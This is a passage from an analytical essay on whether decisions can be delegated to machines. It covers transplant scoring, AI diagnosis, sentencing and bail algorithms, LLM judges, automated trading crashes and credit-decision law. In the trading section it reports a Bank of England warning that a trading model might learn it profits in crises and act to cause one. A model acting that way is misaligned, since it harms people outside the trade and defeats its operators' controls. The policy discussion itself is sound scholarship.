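The transplant would go to the 55-year-old under a rule based on need, to the 30-year-old under a rule based on the best result, and to the 62-year-old under the benefit score. The benefit score also excludes everything after five years. If the transplant would give the 30-year-old another 30 years and the 62-year-old another 12, a score that counted whole lifetimes would rank the younger patient higher.

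After the scheme began, a larger share of livers went to older patients. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Cancer patients can face a similar problem. A patient with a small tumour may seem able to wait because their liver still works well, but the tumour can grow until a transplant no longer helps.

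The scheme's defenders can point out that deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term and that death rates became similar across age groups. Younger patients had also waited longer before the algorithm existed. NHSBT has since updated its survival estimates and run new simulations. But better estimates cannot settle whether to count five years of survival or thirty, because that is a question about fairness.

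People chose the five-year limit, so in one sense they never delegated the moral decision. They did delegate the individual decisions, some more fully than others. A surgeon can turn down a liver for her own patient, but she cannot move that patient up the ranking because the score seems wrong. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued for transparency so that patients and doctors can understand the basis of such decisions. The case for transparency is stronger here than for a defibrillator, because a patient whom the formula wrongly ranks low keeps waiting, and perhaps nobody will notice the mistake.

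### Better than doctors at diagnosis

Unlike these systems, some machines can now diagnose a wide range of illnesses. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science that compared its system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

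These differences are large, and including emergency cases addresses the objection that journals publish very unusual illnesses. Unlike in older quizzes, the system had to decide what to ask instead of receiving a tidy summary. It would be odd to keep assuming that a doctor is the better diagnostician whenever the two disagree.

Simulated cases still leave out things that matter for delegation, such as patients who forget a symptom, hide a drinking habit or get worse while waiting for a scan. Case collections also consist mostly of people with a definite illness, so a high score does not show how many healthy people the system would send for a biopsy. Generalists can also normally call a specialist. In an earlier version of the test, published in 2025, physicians could not look anything up and averaged 20%, so the human score may depend a good deal on the help available.

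Microsoft's results are therefore a strong reason to run trials with real patients, and to let doctors consult such a system in the meantime. They are less useful for deciding what to do after the diagnosis, when two patients with the same disease may reasonably want different things.

### Triage, withdrawal and patients who cannot speak

The precedents had different features in their favour. A human who would arrive too late is no real alternative to the machine, and a narrow task is easier to test. Delegation is also easier to justify when the machine is designed to achieve what the patient wants, because greater accuracy then benefits the patient. The last three rows of the table are proposed extensions.

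| Decision | Too fast or frequent for a human? | Narrow task? | Goal shared with the patient? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator shock | Yes | Yes | Usually | Randomised trials |
| Insulin dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Randomised trials |
| Eye screening | No | Yes | Yes | Accuracy trial, and a trial of attendance |
| Prescription renewal | No | Fairly | Yes | Mostly agreement with doctors |
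| Liver offer | No | Yes | Patients compete | Registry data and simulations |
| Emergency triage | Sometimes | No | Patients compete | Weak for ventilators |
| Withdrawing life support | Rarely | No | Depends on the patient's wishes | Distorted by earlier withdrawals |
| Resuscitation choice for a patient who cannot speak | Sometimes | No | The patient's goal is what the machine must guess | A study of 15 people |

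No single feature is essential for delegating a decision to a machine. Eye screening doesn't need to be fast, and liver patients don't share a goal. But a defender of machine triage can't cite the defibrillator's time pressure and the insulin pump's trials in its favor unless triage has them too.

Triage means deciding whom to treat first, or at all, when there is not enough care for everyone. The closest precedent for machine triage is liver allocation, which supports letting a machine apply a ranking rule that people have debated in public, but not letting it work out for itself whose life should come first.

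Lukas Meier and colleagues, who built an experimental program that gives ethical advice on treatment, suggested that machines might eventually replace human ethical decisions in some settings, such as emergencies with more decisions than people can make. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, doubt that a machine without human input could make such emergencies fairer. Their general doubt is too quick, since H is likely to be high when exhausted people make hundreds of rushed choices. But they make a damaging point about this program, which deliberately left out the principle of justice and so has no standard of fairness for choosing between patients.

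Predicting which patients will survive is also harder than it looks. During the Covid pandemic, many American hospital plans ranked patients for ventilators partly by SOFA, a score of how badly the organs are failing. In 2021, Robert Raschke and colleagues tested it on 675 ventilated Covid patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the score correctly identified the one who died only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Age alone was right 66% of the time, but using age raises the same objection as the case of the 30-year-old and the liver.

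The implanted defibrillator is a poor precedent for letting machines withdraw life support. It constantly decides not to give shocks, and many ethicists think that stopping a treatment is morally no different from not starting it. But the device withholds shocks because the heart is beating safely, whereas a doctor may withdraw a ventilator because the patient would not want to live in the condition that awaits her. The device has no information about what the patient would want. In 2014 Annika Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues examined 125 defibrillators removed from people who had died, and found that 31% of the patients had received shocks in their last 24 hours. Some had orders against resuscitation, but nobody had switched the device off. The shocks had served the patients' goals for years, and only a person could have noticed when they no longer did.

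Withdrawing treatment also makes predictions of death look more accurate than they are. Suppose a system predicts that 100 patients will die, but ten of them would recover with more treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, they all die and the system appears to have been right every time. Human predictions have the same flaw, so this is no reason to trust doctors more. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing predictions where doctors rarely withdraw treatment. Even if a prediction is accurate, a 5% chance of recovery may be worth weeks in intensive care to one patient and not to another, and there is usually time to ask the family what the patient would have chosen.

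Supporters of delegation have their best argument here, because families often misjudge what a patient would want. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which human proxies misstated patients' wishes in about a third of cases. In the paper's own study, 15 people trained an AI agent on their values and compared its choices with their own in five scenarios about resuscitation. The choices matched 86.7% of the time. Taken at face value, that is about 13 mistakes per 100 decisions, compared with about 33 for human proxies.

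But the two figures come from different tests. The participants had just told the agent what they cared about, while a relative may be relying on a conversation from ten years ago. A fair test would give the relative the same answers and scenarios. It would also include a simple rule, such as refusing resuscitation whenever the patient has only weeks to live, because that rule might also match most people's choices.

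Some participants wanted a human to sign off on the agent's choice. Others imagined using it to prompt reflection or to defend their wishes when relatives disagree. Both uses would help even if the agent never decided anything. Researchers could learn more by following patients who lose the ability to decide and later regain it, and asking them whether the agent or their family had judged better.

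## If a machine may diagnose, may it sentence?

Judges and doctors both apply general knowledge to a particular person, often disagree with their colleagues, and can ruin a life with a bad decision. In 2019 the American law professor Eugene Volokh used the comparison to defend AI judges. He argued that if a machine diagnoses illness reliably enough, we should use it whether or not we call it intelligent, and that the same goes for a machine that writes good enough judicial opinions.

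In *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026), Uhl and Pickett used a Polish exam for people early in their judicial careers to measure disagreement. Earlier studies had given judges short summaries and little reason to take care, but this exam lasted hours and mattered to the candidates. According to the University of Cambridge, the same burglar might get probation from one judge and a year in prison from another. If a clinic may let a machine decide who needs an eye specialist, it's fair to ask why a court may not let one decide how long a burglar spends in prison.

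### Better than which judge?

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare sentencing algorithms with actual judges, not ideal ones. An algorithm's opacity or bias counts against it only to the extent that judges are less opaque or biased. Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, agree that a modest improvement on current practice is worth having, but reply that we cannot recognise an improvement without knowing what sentencing should aim at. If an algorithm cut the average burglary sentence from twelve months to eight, some people would call that progress and others a failure.

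The philosopher Jesper Ryberg asks how good an algorithm must be before it may replace a judge, leaving aside its cost, opacity and bias. When the task is predicting who will reoffend, the answer depends on which errors the algorithm makes as well as how many, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose that, among 1,000 offenders, human assessors wrongly label 100 as dangerous and miss 100 who go on to reoffend, while an algorithm wrongly labels 60 and misses 120. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, 180 instead of 200. It spares 40 people needless time in prison, but 20 more offenders go free and commit crimes. It is therefore better only if one of those crimes is less than twice as bad as one needless prison term.

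We could test a sentencing algorithm by whether it gives the same sentences as judges. Ryberg objects that this treats judges as infallible. If prejudice leads a judge to give eight months instead of six, an algorithm that gives six has done better but fails the test. We could instead assess its sentences by the best theory of punishment, but philosophers don't agree on which theory that is. Retributivists, who think punishment should give offenders what they deserve, mostly say that worse crimes deserve worse punishments, but a court can't work out from this whether a burglar should get six months or eight. Ryberg concludes that we cannot yet say when an algorithm is good enough, even if it only advises the judge.

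This conclusion is a little too pessimistic, because some changes would be improvements under any serious theory. For example, we can know that a burglar's sentence should not depend on race without knowing what the right sentence is.

### What would show that a sentence was wrong?

A biopsy or the patient's later health will usually show whether a doctor was right that a lump is cancer, but no later event can show that a burglar deserved an eight-month sentence. Plus Magazine describes an English case in which the Crown Court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment, and the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. The judges disagreed about what the sentence should achieve, so more information about the offender might not have brought them closer to agreement.

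The contrast between diagnosis and sentencing is less sharp than it looks, because pathologists disagree about borderline biopsies and sentencing involves some factual questions, such as whether prison will make a particular offender more dangerous. Sentencing is more like choosing a treatment than making a diagnosis, because it involves deciding what to do about the facts. But a doctor can usually ask what the patient wants, while a court imposes a sentence on someone who does not want it, partly for the benefit of other people.

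The best argument for letting machines diagnose is their record of correct answers. They can't build such a record in sentencing, because nobody can check whether a sentence is correct. Judges' sentences can't be checked either, so this doesn't show that a machine would sentence worse than a judge.

### Bail as a test case

Bail is closer to diagnosis than sentencing is, because a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial is mostly predicting whether that person will return to court or commit a crime. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of bail decisions in New York City, using arrests from 2008 to 2013. They couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that some judges released many more people than others, and that chance largely determined which judge heard a case. They took the defendants whom lenient judges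 had released, let an algorithm pick which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

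These figures come from a simulation, and courts have mostly used much simpler scores. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring its judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that this produced only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Victoria Angelova and colleagues reported in 2023 that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. But in 2025 Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that a risk score did not significantly improve judges' decisions. They also found that following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judges.

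These studies can all be right, because they examined different algorithms in different courts. But a county can't defend a simple scorecard by citing what a more sophisticated algorithm might have done in New York.

Even when predictions are accurate, people dispute whether they are fair. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts have used for bail and sentencing. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor of England and Wales, describes a 2016 investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, white defendants were half as likely as defendants of colour to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

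Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. If 400 people in one group reoffend, 500 must have high scores, including 200 (33%) of the 600 who do not reoffend. If 300 people in the other group reoffend, only 250 have high scores, including 100 (14%) of the 700 who do not reoffend. Whenever the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score that corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both will produce unequal errors of some kind. A court has to decide which inequality matters more, and it cannot determine that from data on reoffending.

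Virginia has given judges risk scores at sentencing too. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on a study of over 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. The recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, but racial bias persisted. The recommendations were only advice and judges still made every decision, so the study doesn't show what would happen if sentencing were delegated to a machine.

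### Language models on the bench

A language model, unlike a risk score, can read the arguments, decide a case and write the judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but precedent did not. The reverse was true of GPT-4o and of law students who had taken part in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts, but none made the model behave more like the judges.

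Only about eight judges saw each version, so the experiment cannot measure the size of these effects precisely. Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it produces a bad result. They add that unless students are better judges than the professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse one.

That does not follow from this case. The defendant was appealing against his conviction, and whether he was guilty does not depend on how likeable he is. A court that bends the rules for sympathetic defendants will also be harder on unsympathetic ones. Sympathy is easier to justify at sentencing, where remorse or a terrible childhood can lawfully reduce the punishment.

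Judges can also object to a bad rule while following it. In a published conversation (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), the federal bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton said she would "hold my nose" and follow a binding precedent she disliked, but might add a footnote explaining her objection and urge the higher court to reconsider. A model that applied the precedent without comment would reach the same result but give the higher court no reason to reconsider the precedent.

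Posner has since described another experiment, in which judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models made no mistakes. Machines may therefore already be better than judges at finding the answer when the law has a definite one.

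Machine judges may also be too easy to persuade. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes a study that used appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States on which the judges had split. Four AI advocates of varying quality argued each side before an AI judge. Every model tested as a judge was "measurably persuadable", according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). Good barristers presumably win more often before human judges too, so this counts against machine judges only if they are easier to sway than human ones.

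Language models also show bias in sentencing. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* examines 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models, which gave heterosexual defendants longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. Some prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) finds that five models did modestly better overall than human benchmarks. The models were much less swayed by prestigious credentials than humans were, but more biased in favour of victims they saw as virtuous.

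### Is consistency evidence of justice?

Supporters of machine sentencing cite consistency more than any other advantage. Gazal-Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence. They treat the average as a minimal benchmark and argue that models that come closer to it than the judges do are also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

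The smaller variation is unsurprising, because asking one model many times is more like questioning one judge repeatedly than questioning 123 people. A sentence can also be close to the average without being close to the right one. Suppose judges' sentences for a crime average six years, with a standard deviation of two years. In the table, each sentence's score is the square of its distance from the right one, so large errors count disproportionately.

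| Right sentence | Judges' average squared error | Machine that always gives 6 years | Machine that always gives 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 years | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 years | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A machine that always gives exactly the judges' average sentence does better than they do, whatever the right sentence is. One that always gives seven years is also closer to that average than most judges would be, but it does worse than they do if the right sentence is below four and a half years. Many philosophers of punishment think courts already punish too harshly. If they are right, a consistent machine that is slightly harsher than the average judge could make sentencing worse. It would also repeat the error for every defendant, whereas some defendants now happen to get a lenient judge.

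Inconsistency is better evidence of injustice than consistency is of justice. If one burglar gets probation and another gets a year for the same crime, at least one of the sentences is probably wrong, but a machine that gave both a year could be wrong in both cases. Consistency also requires treating different cases differently, and two fictional cases are too few to show whether a model does that. In *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a pilot study of 150 cases, the decisions of three models matched the human decision only 56–68% of the time and leaned towards rehabilitation, which may or may not be a fault depending on the purpose of parole.

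In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) argue that people welcome consistency in technical tasks but not in value judgments. Across two experiments in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants rated machine decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration as less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

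Courts depend on public acceptance, so people's doubts about the fairness of machine sentencing count against delegation. But people can be wrong about what is fair, and their views may change as machines become familiar. If a human with the final say is enough to reassure people, there is also a risk that a court will win their trust with a judge who approves every recommendation without reading it.

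### Is predicting a judgment the same as making one?

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI should not replace judges even if nobody could tell its judgments from theirs. Afrouzi imagines a Martian who knows where every particle in the universe is, and so can predict word for word what any human judge will write. A "syntax monster" can do the same from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose the Martian replaces a judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only say that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have written that order. This explains the prediction but gives Tom no reason to pay.

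Afrouzi thinks AI judges have the same defect because they work from correlations, while a legal decision must rest on reasons that are at least meant to justify it. A machine's economic forecast doesn't have this defect, because human economists also work from causes and correlations. A diagnosis seems to be like a forecast, so the argument could explain why a machine may diagnose but not sentence.

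Volokh holds that an AI judge's output only has to be persuasive. The AI must give good reasons for its decision, which everyone can assess, but it doesn't have to explain how it reached that decision. Machines already do well on tests of this kind. In a blinded study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), 16 American law professors rated AI answers to contract law questions above answers by other law professors. However, the study covered short answers for students, not prison sentences.

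Afrouzi replies that reasons supplied afterwards were not the basis of the decision. This matters most in hard cases, where the law allows several outcomes and no independent fact makes one of them right. The losing side then has to accept the outcome largely because a fair process produced it, and Afrouzi thinks a process based on correlations cannot give it that reason.

That is the strongest part of the argument, but it relies on the premise that AI systems can only predict what humans would decide or approve. A chess program that beats every human champion is not predicting what a human would play. Language models also write out reasoning that can influence their answers, though not reliably. Afrouzi sets a low bar for human judges, since even a judge who applies a rule mechanically has that rule as a reason for the decision. If a model's written reasoning identifies the right rule, and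 its decision would change if the rule did, it's hard to see what the model lacks. Researchers can test whether a particular model meets this condition.

Afrouzi admits that juries are a further difficulty, because they decide the most serious cases and give no reasons. One could reply that juries only settle facts, for which correlations are acceptable, but then Afrouzi's argument would not rule out AI jurors.

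### Someone who could stand in the dock

In 2019, the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place. In a democracy, they say, those who pass judgment live under the same laws as the people they judge and may one day face judgment themselves. A machine can't go to prison, so it doesn't meet this condition, however good its decisions are. This defense of human judges doesn't rely on any claim about how machines reason.

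Buckland makes a related point with the story of King Solomon, who proposed cutting a child in two and identified its mother as the woman who begged him to spare it. Buckland thinks Solomon succeeded because he understood basic human emotions. But if human judges matter for that reason, a machine that recognised emotions well enough could replace them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument would still hold if such a machine existed.

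Their view that a judge must be able to end up in the defendant's place distinguishes courts from hospitals, since patients don't insist on an oncologist who could get cancer. But it is unclear how likely that change of places has to be. A wealthy judge is very unlikely to face trial for benefit fraud or for stealing food. If a remote possibility is enough, the requirement gives the defendant little protection. If the judge must face a serious risk, many human judges would not qualify either. The view is more plausible as a claim about respect between equals, but it then depends on whether people are owed a human decision-maker at all.

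### If a trial needs a human, does a killing in war?

In 2012 Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued that killing in war, like a death sentence, requires human judgment. He reasoned that we would not accept a machine that condemned people to death without a human considering their case, and that killing in war is just as final. This is a parity argument for less delegation, and it has no force for anyone who would accept a machine judge.

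The obvious objection is that an enemy soldier gets no lawyer, hearing or appeal, and we do not usually think shooting him is unjust. A court must establish guilt because it punishes people for what they have done, whereas an army attacks to stop a threat, and a conscript may be a lawful target without being guilty of anything.

Asaro can reply that only one feature of a trial has to carry over to war, that a person considers the evidence before someone dies. But he would then have to explain why this feature is essential in war when the others are not. The comparison with a trial is least convincing for a gun that shoots down missiles, and most convincing for the planned killing of a named suspect far from any battle. In that second case, there is time to examine the evidence, the suspect's past conduct is often part of the case for killing them, and the decision looks much like a death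 sentence.

### What courts may delegate now

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Courts may use such systems, subject to duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act's ban on using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime has applied since February 2025, and the amendment left it in place.

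Elsewhere, the rules are mostly guidance. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, allows judges to experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Private arbitration, which both sides can agree to, has gone further. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform.

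Buckland suggests that a well-trained clerk or a sophisticated program could handle thousands of formulaic matters, such as straightforward traffic offences. That is sensible where the law fixes the penalty and the driver admits the offence, because almost nothing is left to judge.

The rules are less clear about judges who sign what a machine has written. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines "simulated judgments", which a language model helps to write while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. A judge with forty cases to finish by Friday may read only the draft, find it persuasive and sign it. The judgment would look the same as if the judge had worked through the evidence first.

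## Why may machines trade and lend?

Financial markets delegated decisions to machines earlier and more completely than courts, hospitals or armies, and few people protested. Supporters of wider delegation often cite this as a precedent. They ask why a program may commit billions of dollars without anyone checking each order but may not decide a benefit claim or a prison sentence. But trading and lending are very different precedents, because a trading program mostly risks money belonging to the firm that runs it or its clients, while a lending program decides whether somebody else gets a loan.

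### How an automated trading firm works

Many automated trading firms are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices. A firm might offer to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01, earning two cents each time it does both. People choose the strategy, test the program, and decide how many shares it may hold and how much it may lose before it must stop. The program sets the prices and may change them thousands of times a second. Staff can switch it off, so formally they are on the loop. But most orders go through before anyone could look at them, so the firm has delegated the individual decisions.

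A person could not do this job, because a market maker whose prices are even a second old will lose money to faster traders. But other people's machines created much of the need for speed, as with drones that attack within seconds.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Its program sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, first absorbed some of these contracts and then passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade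 on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All this trading counted as volume. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a 9% rule raises sales from 900 to 4,500, even if no new buyer has appeared.

The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, then rose 6.4% in the next 23. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC, the US markets regulator, counts over 20,000 trades in individual shares at prices more than 60% away from the shares' values moments before. Some of these trades were at a penny and others at $100,000, and many came from ordinary investors' orders. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The futures stopped falling after the exchange's own software paused trading in them for five seconds.

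Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had a more straightforward accident on 1 August 2012. It installed new code incorrectly, which reactivated a defective function that it had left in its system years earlier. The system no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to the SEC (2013). Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Its system had produced 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff later made things worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly.

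Knight could have stopped much sooner. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk monitor was not connected to its orders, so the orders continued after the firm had passed its own capital limits. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks automatically. Firms and exchanges now rely on several layers of control.

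| Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Reject orders that are too large, too far from the market price or beyond the firm's capital limit | The firm sets the limits too high |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Nobody uses it in time |
| Price bands and trading halts | Block trades outside a set range, or stop trading for a while | Buyers stay away after the halt |
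| Cancellation | Reverses trades at clearly mistaken prices | Trades at slightly less mistaken prices stand |

The first kind of failure has already happened. Merrill Lynch disrupted the market at least 15 times between 2012 and 2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). For one stock, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, although only about 79,000 traded on a typical day. Market-wide halts also existed before the 2010 flash crash, but Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that prices never fell far enough to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the thresholds, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now generally stops stock trading for 15 minutes. They also introduced price bands for individual stocks, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*.

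### What made automated trading tolerable?

One explanation is that trading firms mainly risk their own money. This fits Knight, whose loss nearly bankrupted it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports. It fits the flash crash less well, because the fund was investing its clients' savings and many of the worst trades belonged to ordinary investors.

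That argument fails for a crash that harms people who never traded. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how this could happen. Many firms' programs could take similar positions and sell together when prices fall, forcing others to sell too. The turmoil could then make it harder and more expensive for businesses to borrow. A bakery that loses its overdraft never agreed to that risk. The trading firm also has too little reason to prevent the crash, because it cannot lose more than it has. If a firm with $1 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of a crash that would wipe it out and cost other people $50 billion, its expected loss is $1 million and theirs is $50 million.

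Another explanation is that money can be repaid, but in practice markets repay only some losses. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled only trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier ones, so an investor who had sold 55% too low did not get her shares back. After Knight's accident, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to bear the remaining losses. The exchanges had a good reason to be strict, because every cancellation also takes something away from the person on the other side, who may have done nothing wrong. If the bakery closes, cancelling trades will not reopen it, and nobody could list everyone the crash had harmed.

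The best explanation is that institutions contain the machines' errors. Other firms carried on trading after Knight's accident, and most prices recovered from the flash crash within the hour. But institutions have failed to contain crashes that harm people who never traded. Regulators designed many of the present controls after particular failures, and the next failure may be different.

Human traders can also cause financial disasters. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid his losses for years and bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995, and the stock market crashed in 1929, before computers were used to trade. The possibility of a crash therefore counts in H as well as in M. It counts more heavily in M if machines are more likely than humans to make the same mistake at once.

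The main worry about newer AI is that it could make firms trade alike. The five-second pause worked in 2010 because enough traders thought prices had fallen too far. If most firms relied on the same few models, they might all still want to sell when the pause ended. The Bank of England is testing for this kind of herding by AI agents, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank also warns that a model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to cause one. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks generative AI could make markets either more or less stable, but she points to "the inability to fully audit trades executed by algorithms" as a problem for regulators, in remarks quoted by National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading*.

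Anyone who cites automated trading as a precedent for delegating other decisions to machines has to show that similar controls exist for those decisions. An exchange can halt all of its traders at once, for example, but no one can pause both sides of a war, even briefly.

Trading also attracts little protest because a trade is not a judgment about anyone. A market maker's program usually has no information about who is buying, and it does not assess whether they deserve the shares.

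### When the machine decides about someone else

A lending program estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and an applicant who is refused may be unable to get a home or the car she needs for work. The lender chose the machine and keeps most of the savings, while the applicant suffers much of the harm from a wrong refusal. Because the lender risks its own money, it has a strong motive to avoid bad loans but a much weaker one to avoid refusing good borrowers. Suppose it earns $500 from a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 from one that is not. It will then refuse anyone whose risk of default is above about 9%, even though ten out of eleven people just over that line would have repaid. A human lender has the same incentives, so they are a reason to regulate lending rather than to exclude machines from it.

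European law does treat machines differently. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

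Article 22 makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 22 therefore allows a good deal of automated lending. Often the machine can decide first, and a human looks at the case only if the applicant asks.

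Under the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can itself count as the decision. The CJEU feared that applicants would otherwise face a gap in protection between the agency and the lender. According to the law firm Michalsons, it sent the case back to a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

A second case, decided in February 2025, concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would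 weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the general prohibition with permission to automate most significant decisions, though it kept tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People must still be told about the decision and be able to challenge it and obtain human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would settle an old dispute in lenders' favour, because a human can nearly always decide on a loan, though more slowly.

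Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for an explanation and a human review of the decision if a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing. Unlike the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, these apply even if the processing is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee click "approve".

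### The American rule on reasons

American law comes closer to human-machine parity. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone a loan must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This applies whether a bank manager or a neural network made the decision. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score does not satisfy Regulation B.

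The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, warned in 2022 that using an algorithm too complicated to understand did not excuse a lender from the duty to give reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance on consumer finance, but the duty comes from the act itself, so it does not depend on the warning.

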